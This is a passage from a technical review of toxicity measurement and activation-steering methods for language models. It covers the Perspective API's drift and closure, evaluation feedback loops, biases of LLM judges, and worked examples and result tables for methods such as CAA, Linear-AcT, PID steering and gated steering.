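Jigsaw designed Perspective to help moderate online comments, not to grade language models. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online. The developers concluded that abuse silences people, so moderation could protect speech as well as restrict it. They worked with Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which shared 16 million moderated comments. Websites used the scores to warn people before they posted, to sort comments for human moderators, or to publish low-scoring comments without review. A person could still overrule the score in the first two uses.

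The service launched in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. It was free and fast, eventually covered 18 languages, and was unusually well documented for a commercial tool. Once some researchers had used it, others had to use it too to get comparable results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data, and 61 to test language models. The other 18 critiqued it. The true total is probably higher, because they could not obtain 57 other papers that their search found.

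Much of the testing relied on RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range of scores, and cut each sentence in two. A language model continues the first half, often 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. One common measure is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. The benchmark therefore uses Perspective's scores to select the sentences, sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and evaluate the continuations.

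Jigsaw kept retraining the system because people invent new insults, but it did not number the versions or announce every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the output of 37 models ranked on HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same. HELM's main measure changed by only 0.018 on average, but the models were so close together that small changes reordered them.

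Researchers often copied older methods' results from earlier papers and scored only their own method. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a new method could look less toxic just because it was scored later. Pozzobon and colleagues found that one method's worst-case score dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 percent within months of publication. They recommend rescoring all the texts being compared, which will be impossible after Perspective closes.

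### How one instrument rewards its own errors

Developers also used Perspective before testing, to prepare training data. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text, and other researchers used its scores as labels for training new classifiers. If developers then use Perspective to score the finished model, any mistakes the model learned from it count as correct behavior.

Suppose the tool wrongly labels many fair accusations of corruption as toxic and misses some polite abuse. A developer filters the training text with it, so the model is trained on fewer of these accusations. The developer then uses the tool's scores to choose toxic and non-toxic examples, and trains or steers the model away from the toxic ones, which include fair accusations. Finally, the developer tests the result with the same tool. These invented figures compare 1,000 replies from that model with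 1,000 from a model whose developer relied on careful human judgements.

| | Abusive replies | Fair accusations | Replies the tool flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any treatment | 50 | 50 | 80 (40 of each) |
| Developer follows human judgements | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Developer follows the tool | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The second developer's model gets a perfect score even though it is more abusive and suppresses 40 fair accusations. The first developer's model scores worse because the tool mislabels something it does right. If developers keep whichever model scores best, they will keep the tool's errors. Running more tests with the same tool won't reveal those errors, which can only be found using labels from an independent source.

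Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop convincingly, but their evidence is published practice, and they haven't measured the size of the effect. The effect would also vary in degree, since a second classifier trained on Jigsaw's ratings would share some of Perspective's errors and correct others. Because of this loop, a steering direction computed from texts that Perspective had labelled would need to be evaluated with something other than Perspective.

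### What replaces it

Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service. It attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it behaved, but they won't be able to score a new model's output with it after December 31.

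The alternatives share some of its problems. Detoxify, a free downloadable classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the service without renaming it. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies. This makes the definition of toxicity visible, but researchers who write different policies are measuring different things.

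Many researchers now ask a general language model whether a text is toxic. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, takes this approach because Perspective's scores could change between versions. A commercial language model can also change or disappear, so the approach helps only if researchers record the exact model and instructions, and preferably use a model they can keep. Language models can read a whole conversation and apply a stated definition, which gives them an advantage over Perspective, but they don't all apply the definition in the same way. Oesterling and colleagues compared five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families and found that any two gave conflicting safety labels on 10 to 20 percent of items.

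Yue and Vance compared seven language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that all seven flagged comments containing "you" as toxic too often. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of those without "you" or a related form, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

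The pattern was just as strong among comments to which no rater had objected, which suggests that the model wasn't detecting something the raters had missed. Replies deep in a conversation address someone more often, so Haiku's labels falsely showed toxicity rising as conversations went on, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Including the previous comment in Haiku's input made the false rise larger. The bias didn't appear in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter less for grading a model's output than for studying forums.

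Researchers commonly validate an automatic judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but that check would have missed this fault. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma 3 did. Yet Haiku's ratings still showed toxicity rising, while the raters' and Gemma's showed it falling. A judge with fewer errors overall can produce a false trend if those errors are unevenly spread across the comments being compared.

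Language models can also recreate the loop. Schouten and colleagues used GPT-4o to select toxic Reddit conversations and to label 125,000 comments for training. People rated the test comments, which is a safeguard, but they saw only conversations that GPT-4o had selected. If GPT-4o missed a form of abuse, the raters had little chance of finding it.

Yue and Vance's solution uses the language model's scores to help decide which comments people should rate, then uses those human ratings to correct the model's estimates. A thousand human ratings were enough to rule out the false rise. The correction brings the result back to what a majority of raters would have said, so it would still not reflect the views of the two people who found Hale's comment very toxic.

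## How a concept direction is computed and applied

To compute a toxicity direction, a developer can run comments that people have labelled toxic or not toxic through a language model and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The developer can then use the difference to steer the model, but still has to choose the examples, the layer, the steering strength, the judge that scores the output, and how much damage to the text is acceptable for a lower toxicity score.

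### From examples to a direction

Computing a concept direction usually starts with contrast pairs, which are texts meant to differ only in the concept. For toxicity, "Reed is a corrupt coward" might be paired with "Reed may have taken money and avoids questions about it". The pairs need to match closely because anything else that separates the toxic texts from the neutral ones also ends up in the direction. If the toxic comments were mostly about politics and the neutral ones about gardening, steering a model away from toxicity would also steer it away from politics.

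Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA), matched their pairs unusually closely. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter gives the answer that shows the behaviour under study, such as flattering the user, and the other gives the opposite answer. Turner and colleagues had computed each direction from a single pair, but Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds, so the quirks of any one pair mostly cancelled out. CAA is still a standard point of comparison. Later researchers have used fewer examples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for instance, uses 50 texts that show the concept and 50 that don't, all generated by another program, so the direction partly reflects how that program portrays the concept.

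The choice of examples also determines what the model moves toward. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average activation for general text from the average for a set of target texts, so they didn't need a set of opposite examples. They used the result to steer GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. Using ordinary non-toxic comments as the target made the continuations less toxic without making them much more positive. Toxicity fell further when the target texts were "loving" ones written by GPT-3.5, but the tone also became more positive. A developer who looked only at the toxicity scores would pick the loving examples, and might then get a summary in which Hale and Reed sound like friends.

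Next, the developer runs every text through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own activation, so the developer either keeps the last token's, which can draw on everything before it, or averages over the whole text. Developers usually find the layer by trial and error, which *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls a brute-force search. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes abruptly, as with refusals, where the separation appeared between layers 9 and 10. The best layer also depends on the test. A developer who scored layers by toxicity alone might choose a different one from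 a developer who also checked whether summaries preserved the facts.

The direction is then a simple difference of means:

v = (mean of the neutral activations) − (mean of the toxic activations)

Some researchers instead train a linear classifier to separate the groups and use its weights as the direction. Others use principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between pairs vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews several such methods and uses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

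To steer, the developer adds a multiple of v to the current activation h at the chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

CAA does this at every token after the user's prompt. Here v points from toxic to neutral, so a positive α lowers toxicity. If v pointed the other way, a negative α would lower it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the toxic examples average (3, 1) and the neutral ones average (1, 2). The difference from toxic to neutral is

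v = (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1)

The model is about to write an insult, and its activation is (4, 2). With α set to 0.5, the steered activation is

h' = (4, 2) + 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (3, 2.5)

A developer can also remove whatever part of the activation lies along the toxic direction, which researchers call projecting it out. The toxic direction is v reversed, (2, −1). Multiplying its entries by those of the activation and adding the results gives 4 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 6. Dividing by the direction's squared length, 2² + (−1)² = 5, gives 1.2, so the activation contains 1.2 times the toxic direction. Subtracting that leaves

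h' = (4, 2) − 1.2 × (2, −1) = (1.6, 3.2)

Now suppose the same steered model writes a notice of the library's opening hours, with an activation of (2, 3).

| | Insult | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Adding half the difference | (3, 2.5) | (1, 3.5) |
| Projecting out the toxic direction | (1.6, 3.2) | (1.6, 3.2) |

Addition moved the notice's activations exactly as far as the insult's, even though the notice contained nothing toxic. Projection moved them only a sixth as far, but it left the two texts with identical activations, because they had differed only along the toxic direction. In this example, the model cannot distinguish the two texts from that layer on.

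*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model that loses the ability to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce toxic text more often. It could also have trouble reporting accurately that one person had insulted another.

### Why too much strength breaks the text

The number α has no natural scale. The same value can be a nudge at one layer and a shove at another, because activations and the differences between them vary in size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore measures the push relative to the activation it changes:

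ρ = (length of h' − h) / (length of h)

Moving the insult from (4, 2) to (3, 2.5) gives a ρ of 1.12 / 4.47, or 0.25. In that study, which steered models from English into Chinese, many effective settings had a fairly small ρ, and text was more often broken when ρ was large.

The likely reason is that later layers were trained to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, which fill only a small part of the space. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its explanation on this idea. A strong push moves an activation out of that region, and the remaining layers turn it into words unreliably. With α set to 3, the insult in the example would move to (−2, 5), which is past the neutral mean and farther from it than the insult started.

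The damage can also accumulate from token to token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steered activations drifting in length or direction until the text becomes repetitive and its perplexity rises. Part of its remedy is to rescale each steered activation to its original length. This helped consistently in tests that included reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

Coherence can drop steeply as the strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful behaviour at 16 layers at once and asked it 313 questions. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. Those strengths don't carry over to other models or concepts, so developers try several values and pick one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the current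 practice ad hoc. Panickssery and colleagues capped their strengths after both GPT-4 and human readers found that larger ones made the text worse.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that scores on standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict when steered text would lose coherence. Text also became incoherent sooner when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Steering away from toxicity may therefore be safer than steering toward an extreme style, although too much suppression also damaged the text.

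### Matching the spread as well as the average

Adding v shifts every activation by the same amount, even if toxic activations are more spread out than neutral ones. Suppose one entry has the values 1, 3 and 5 in three toxic texts, and 0, 1 and 2 in three neutral texts. The averages are 3 and 1, so ordinary steering subtracts 2 and produces −1, 1 and 3. The average now matches that of the neutral texts, but two of the three values lie outside their range. Halving each original value and then subtracting 0.5 instead gives 0, 1 and 2, the same values as in the neutral texts. An operation that multiplies and then adds, like this one, is called an affine map.

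Singh and colleagues derived the smallest changes, measured by squared distance, that would make the two groups match. If only the averages have to match, the smallest change is to add the difference of means, which gives ordinary steering a theoretical justification. If the covariance has to match too (how much each entry varies, and which entries vary together), the smallest change is a particular affine map. When they applied these maps to a model's output, they changed only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the neutral one. In the two-dimensional example, that rule would steer the insult but not the opening hours.

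*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Its method, Linear-AcT, handles each entry separately. It sorts the toxic values and the neutral values, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line through the pairs. For the six values above, the line halves each toxic value and subtracts 0.5. Treating entries separately takes little compute but ignores how they vary together. The method works through the layers in order because a change at one layer alters the input to the next.

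Linear-AcT also replaces α with a strength λ, which normally runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full move from the toxic distribution to the neutral one). When Rodríguez and colleagues steered models to write about chosen subjects, Linear-AcT worked best at about 1, while a plain shift of the mean worked best at about 2.5. A developer therefore has less searching to do for a good strength, but must still decide whether a full move is desirable. The same calculation works for any concept with enough examples, and Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that it could lead to censorship tools.

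### Correcting with feedback

A fixed push can also overshoot its target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), increasing the strength of a fixed push moved Qwen3.6-27B's activations steadily farther from their target, while methods that aimed at a target point stayed much closer to it. Engineers have long handled overshoot in heating systems and aircraft by measuring the remaining error and correcting for it.

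*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common of these techniques, the PID controller. In a thermostat, the proportional part (P) supplies heat according to the gap between the room's temperature and the target, but if heat keeps leaking out, the room settles slightly too cold. The integral part (I) adds up past gaps and removes that remaining error, but it can overheat the room. The derivative part (D) responds to how fast the gap is changing, which reduces the overheating.

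In PID steering, successive layers take the place of successive moments. The gap r(k) is the difference between the neutral and toxic means at layer k, and the push at that layer is

u(k) = K<sub>p</sub> r(k) + K<sub>i</sub> × (sum of the earlier gaps) + K<sub>d</sub> × (r(k) − r(k − 1))

Suppose the gaps at three layers, measured along one line, are 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, ordinary steering pushes by 1.2. PID steering pushes by 1.2 + 0.35 − 0.015, or about 1.54, because the earlier pushes left a persistent gap. With PID steering, the developer has to choose three constants as well as a strength.

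The developer calculates these gaps in advance from the training examples. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that PID steering therefore isn't really feedback, because its pushes don't respond to the current activation. Their method, A-LQR, measures how far the current activation is from a target along the direction and pushes in proportion to that distance. If the target in the two-dimensional example is the neutral mean's position, the push is six times as large for the insult as for the opening hours. A-LQR also estimates how a push at one layer will affect later layers, and balances the size of the pushes against the remaining error.

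### Steering only when the concept appears

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the push, which limits more directly how far the harmless notice moves. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. For each token, the gate is the classifier's estimate of how much the activation resembles those from the toxic sentences. If the gate is 0.9 for the insult and 0.1 for the notice, adding half the difference moves the insult to (3.1, 2.45) and the notice only to (1.9, 3.05). The method, DSAS, can be added to other steering methods, including CAA and Linear-AcT's successor.

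One experiment tested the effect of the gate by steering a model away from bananas, a stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model wrote a story about an old man in a forest. With ungated CAA, the steered model wrote about a "User" class in a computer program instead. With the gate, it wrote a story similar to the original, about an old man with many children.

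*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each entry of an activation. An entry gets a push only if it distinguished the toxic examples from the neutral ones far better than chance, and if its current value is more likely for toxic text than for neutral text. In the two-dimensional example, assume that both entries pass the first test and that both groups are equally spread out. The insult's first entry, 4, is nearer the toxic average of 3 than the neutral average of 1, so it gets a push. Its second entry, 2, equals the neutral average, so it stays where it is. The result is (3, 2) instead of (3, 2.5), and the activation for the opening hours doesn't change.

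Gates protect text that looks nothing like the toxic examples. They protect Hale's accusation less, because a gate trained on examples that include fair but harsh accusations will open for "corrupt coward" as readily as for abuse.

### How far toxicity falls, and by whose measure

The main results come from small or mid-sized open models. Singh and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. The others also used RealToxicityPrompts, except Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who used a newer set built to provoke toxic replies. RoBERTa is a language model that researchers often turn into a classifier.

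| Method | Model steered | Judge | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance matching (Singh and colleagues) | GPT-2 large | Perspective API | 0.39 → 0.29 (highest score of 25, averaged) | 24.7 → 30.7 (output) |
| Linear-AcT (Rodríguez and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% → 0.56% | 6.7 → 8.0 (output) |
| Linear-AcT | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | 13.42% → 4.14% | Same output |
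| PID (Nguyen and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% → 0.51% | 6.7 → 7.0 (output) |
| PID | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | 13.42% → 2.90% | Same output |
| PID | Llama 3 8B | RoBERTa classifier | 5.80% → 0.72% | 5.7 → 6.1 (output) |
| PID | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 15.00% → 4.36% | Same output |
| A-LQR (Skifstad and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | RoBERTa classifier | 4.16% → 0.18% | 9.0 → 12.3 (output) |
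| CAA with DSAS (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | RoBERTa classifier | 29.39% → 9.79% | 10.7 → 11.0 (Wikipedia) |
| DSAS with GAPS (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | RoBERTa classifier | 6.52% → 0.48% | 16.1 → 16.5 (Wikipedia) |

The drop of about a quarter in GPT-2 large's toxicity score is now mainly of historical interest. Matching the covariance helped, since matching the averages alone lowered the score only to 0.33. But Singh and colleagues computed the maps from comments in Jigsaw's public competition and scored the output with Jigsaw's Perspective, so the same errors could have affected both the steering and the test. DExperts, an older method that uses two extra models, scored 0.21 with lower perplexity. That figure came from an earlier paper, which may have used a different version of Perspective.

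The newer results depend heavily on which model judges toxicity. Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 according to the RoBERTa classifier, but only 3.2 according to Llama 3 8B on the same continuations. Llama still classified about 4 percent of the steered continuations as toxic, roughly the share that the classifier had flagged before steering. PID steering's reductions, by factors of 8.2 and 8.1, also come from the classifier. In Nguyen and colleagues' own results, the factors are 4.6 and 3.4 when Llama is the judge, although they write that the figures hold for both kinds of judge. With QVQ-72B, a larger language model, the factors are 4.2 and 3.2.

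Large ratios can also depend on very few continuations. Out of 1,000, the classifier flagged about 42 before Linear-AcT and five or six after it, so a handful of borderline cases would change the ratio a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Linear-AcT, they got 1.00 percent instead of 0.56. When Skifstad and colleagues ran PID steering on Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 4.16 to 0.86 percent, a factor of just under five. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it rose from 3.26 to 3.52 percent. Each team's own method did best or nearly best in its own comparison. The evidence that steering can lower a classifier's toxicity score is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which method does it best. Rodríguez and colleagues even found that a plain shift of the mean, applied layer by layer, reduced toxicity as much as Linear-AcT.

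The 2026 results for gates add evidence that selective steering does less damage for a given reduction in toxicity. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA alone reduced toxicity to 14.19 percent, and adding the DSAS gate reduced it to 9.79 percent within the same limits on damage. On Gemma 3 4B, toxicity was 3.52 percent with DSAS alone and 0.48 percent when Fereidouni and colleagues added their gates. On the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, the reduction was smaller, from 4.06 to 2.32 percent.

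However, these studies measured damage mostly on harmless text, by testing how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia sentences and answered questions from MMLU, a common test of knowledge. A gate should stay nearly closed on such text, so the model could do well on both measures and still write nonsense whenever the gate opened. In the banana experiment, for example, the gated model avoided bananas when given the opening "A monkey loves eating", but continued with "numbers" and then "He lives in the file". This is only one reply, with steering at double strength, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Measuring the perplexity of the replies, as Rodríguez, Nguyen and Skifstad and their colleagues did, is a better check.

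Someone also has to decide how much damage to accept, and that choice affects which method looks best. Rodríguez and colleagues reported the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than one point. Both studies of gates allowed a 5 percent rise in perplexity and a 3 percent fall in the exam score. Skifstad and colleagues required only an "acceptable margin", and the perplexity of A-LQR's output on Gemma 2 2B rose by 37 percent. A developer could also stop at the strength where summaries begin to lose accurate accusations, but none of these studies did.

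## Whether one direction can capture toxicity

Developers name a direction after the examples they computed it from, but it may capture less than the name suggests. A "toxicity direction" might represent only swearing, or swearing mixed with anger about politics, and steering away from it would still lower the output's score on a toxicity classifier.

The idea that one direction could be enough comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, describe it as the assumption behind adding a fixed vector: language models represent concepts as straight-line directions in activation space. Applied to toxicity, it means that for any text

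(activation of the toxic version) − (activation of the neutral version) ≈ c × v

where v is the same direction every time and only the amount c varies. Swearing at a referee, sneering at immigrants and threatening a councillor would then differ in degree but not in direction.

The evidence that models represent each concept as a single linear direction is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) cites research that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to change the model's behaviour. But it also cites findings of nonlinear representations in small models and of features that take up several dimensions. Researchers have to check the hypothesis for each concept.

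A direction captures toxicity if it is complete, meaning it covers everything that counts as toxic under the definition in use, and pure, meaning it covers nothing else. A direction for swear words would be incomplete because it would miss polite contempt. A direction for general hostility might be complete but impure, because steering a model away from it would also soften a fair report of a quarrel.

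### Parallel directions and a list of swear words

*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that toxicity lies along a common line. The researchers ran GPT-2 Medium on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and scored the first ten tokens of each continuation with Detoxify, the classifier that treats all profanity as toxic.

Duan and colleagues began with the feed-forward block in each layer, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activation. Earlier researchers had labeled individual vectors toxic because they point toward swear words. Multiplying the weights of these vectors by ten made the output much more toxic, but suppressing them lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08, since the remaining vectors could still add up to the same push. When Duan and colleagues flipped the signs of the weights so that the whole sum pointed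 away from a toxic direction, the score fell toward 0. It stayed close to 1 when the sum pointed toward that direction. The direction of the sum therefore affects toxicity more than any single vector in it does.

Duan and colleagues then computed a direction for each layer from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. To see what a direction represents, they multiplied it by the table that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each word, and listed the highest-scoring words. For the middle layers, these were swear words. For the first layers, they were ordinary words such as "Painter" and "favour", and for the last layer, they were single letters and punctuation. They ranked the directions by how many of their top words appeared on a published list of bad words, and compared the top five directions. These five came from the middle and later layers and were nearly parallel,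 with cosine similarities close to 1 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

The ranking makes this a finding about swearing. Five directions that all point toward words on one list are likely to be close to one another, and a direction for polite contempt would have had few listed words at the top, so it would never have entered the comparison. A further check has a similar weakness. Duan and colleagues added 100 times the layer 14 direction to the average activations of layers 1 and 24, and the top words became swear words there too. But they read those words straight from the table, without running the layers in between. That step is linear. If E is the table, x the average activation and d the direction, then

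E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

and a large enough multiple of a swear-word direction will produce swear words whatever it is added to.

GloSS, a method built on these results, gathers the directions that score well on the word list and finds the subspace that accounts for most of their variation. It then removes that subspace permanently from the model's parameters. If the toxic directions were all the same, the subspace would have one dimension. The table compares GloSS with ProFS, an older method that removes a separate subspace at each layer.

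| Model | Dimensions removed by GloSS | Toxicity before | After ProFS | After GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 of 1,024 | 0.480 | 0.268 | 0.208 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| OPT 6.7B | 21 of 4,096 | 0.465 | 0.435 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 of 4,096 | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.271 |

Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect, so these directions are specifically connected to the toxicity score. They make up about 1 percent or less of the available dimensions, although the count depends partly on how much variation the researchers chose to keep. But in the three larger models, between 62 and 76 percent of the original score remained after the subspace was removed. The test was about as favourable as possible to the idea that the subspace captures all of toxicity, because the subspace was built from swear words and the classifier is sensitive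 to them.

### Examples that gave no usable direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, set stricter requirements. Adding more of a direction should steadily strengthen the behaviour, removing the direction should stop it, and replies on unrelated subjects should barely change. They looked for concept cones, which are sets of several directions where any mixture without negative weights also controls the behaviour.

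Their main subject was truth, narrowly defined as answering "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, animals and chemical elements. In Gemma 2 9B they found a five-dimensional cone, and removing directions drawn at random from it turned 97 percent of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, only 27 percent changed, although a single direction had worked every time. In the larger model, the ordinary difference of means overlapped with just one of the five axes, and only weakly (cosine 0.23). A single direction can therefore control a concept very well and still leave out most of the directions that also control it.

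For toxicity they used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups, much of it hateful without slurs. They computed a difference-of-means direction and removed it. The models no longer refused outright but still didn't write anything toxic. A second way of computing a direction produced unintelligible text. They couldn't train a cone because they had no valid direction to start from.

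This failure deserves limited weight. Yu and colleagues give it one paragraph in an appendix, without figures. They also failed to find a cone for sentiment, which other researchers had found to be linear, so their procedure may be at fault. The direction they found seems to have been more about recognising requests that call for a refusal than about writing abuse, and a model could use different activations for the two.

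Still, the contrast with GloSS is suggestive. Duan and colleagues selected examples for swear words and found nearly parallel directions, while Yu and colleagues found nothing usable with hateful claims in mostly ordinary words. The comparison is loose because GPT-2 Medium was not trained to refuse, and the other study used chat models. Running both kinds of example through the same model would be a cleaner experiment.

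### Directions that change with the text

If toxic texts fall into several groups, a single direction may be an average that suits none of them. Suppose swearing examples average (4, 0) and their neutral counterparts (1, 0), while expressions of contempt average (0, 4) and their counterparts (0, 1). With equal numbers of each, the overall toxic mean is (2, 2) and the neutral mean (0.5, 0.5), so the ordinary steering vector is (−1.5, −1.5). Adding it to a typical swearing text gives

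(4, 0) + (−1.5, −1.5) = (2.5, −1.5)

The vector is incomplete because the first entry has moved only half as far as it should, and impure because the second has changed when it should have stayed the same.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lets the direction vary with the activation. Its method, CHaRS, sorts the toxic and the neutral activations into clusters and matches them using optimal transport, so that each toxic cluster has its own shift toward nearby neutral ones. For a new activation, it blends these shifts according to how close the activation is to each toxic cluster. If the swearing cluster's shift gets nine tenths of the weight and the contempt cluster's gets one tenth, the swearing text moves by (−2.7, −0.3) to (1.3, −0.3), close to the neutral mean for swearing.

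On Llama 3 8B, a RoBERTa classifier rated 4.80 percent of continuations toxic without steering, 1.93 percent with Linear-AcT and 1.23 percent with CHaRS. A Llama model used as the judge rated 14.60, 7.73 and 4.80 percent toxic, respectively. CHaRS also produced the least toxic text on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, followed by Linear-AcT, though on Gemma the difference was within the variation between runs. Linear-AcT fits a separate line to each entry of the activation, so CHaRS improved on a method that was already more flexible than one fixed vector. CHaRS also disturbed ordinary text a little more, raising perplexity on Wikipedia from 9.17 to 9.85, compared with 9.32 for Linear-AcT.

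A variant of CHaRS that kept only the main ways in which the shifts differ did about as well, at 1.17 percent. This suggests that capturing toxicity takes a handful of directions, rather than one or hundreds. It doesn't show what distinguishes the toxicity clusters, which might separate swearing from contempt, or politics from sport. Abdullaev and colleagues used a standard clustering method that divides any collection into however many groups the user chooses, and the meaningful groups they illustrate consist of harmful requests, not toxic comments.

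Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, used a fixed subspace but found it differently. They collected a model's own toxic continuations, scored each with a classifier, then masked one word at a time and marked a word as toxic if masking it lowered the score enough. For each marked word, they calculated which change in the last layer's activation would most increase that word's probability, and kept the main directions among these changes. Removing half of each activation's component in that subspace cut Mistral 7B's toxicity on Detoxify from 50.39 to 31.39 percent, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19. GPT-J 6B's toxicity fell from 50.89 to 36.21 percent.

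GPT-2 Medium hardly moved, from 54.25 to 53.93 percent. Singh, Xu and colleagues put this down to the limited capacity of small models, but a competing method in their own comparison brought the same model down to 24.49 percent, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. There is also a mathematical reason to read the subspace narrowly. At the last layer, the change that most increases a word's probability is that word's row in the output table, minus the average row of the words the model was expecting:

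gradient = w(marked word) − Σ p(word) × w(word)

The subspace is therefore close to a list of words the classifier objects to, written as vectors.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) present the most flexible approach in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They trained one network to remove the toxicity label from an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the result and a label. To steer, they rebuilt the activation twice, once with the toxic label and once with the non-toxic label, and added the difference to the original. Because the networks are nonlinear, the direction and size of this difference can vary with each activation.

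Stronger steering usually makes the text drift off topic, so Simai and colleagues compared methods at settings where the continuations stayed about equally similar to the prompt. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B had a toxicity score of 0.163, a perplexity of 3.44 and a similarity of 0.387. The table gives toxicity, with perplexity in brackets.

| Similarity to the prompt | One added vector | Affine map | Nonlinear map |
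|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 | 0.076 (4.03) | 0.078 (3.94) | 0.074 (3.81) |
| About 0.30 | 0.047 (4.98) | 0.034 (5.28) | 0.037 (4.77) |
| About 0.26 | 0.029 (6.60) | 0.018 (7.66) | 0.018 (6.86) |

With mild steering, one vector more than halved toxicity, and the nonlinear map offered almost no improvement beyond slightly more fluent text. With strong steering, one vector left about 60 percent more toxicity than either alternative. A single direction therefore captures much of what an automatic score counts as toxic, and more elaborate maps capture some of the rest. But these results depend on that score, and we can infer little from them about contempt expressed in ordinary words.

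### Why a readable concept may not control the text

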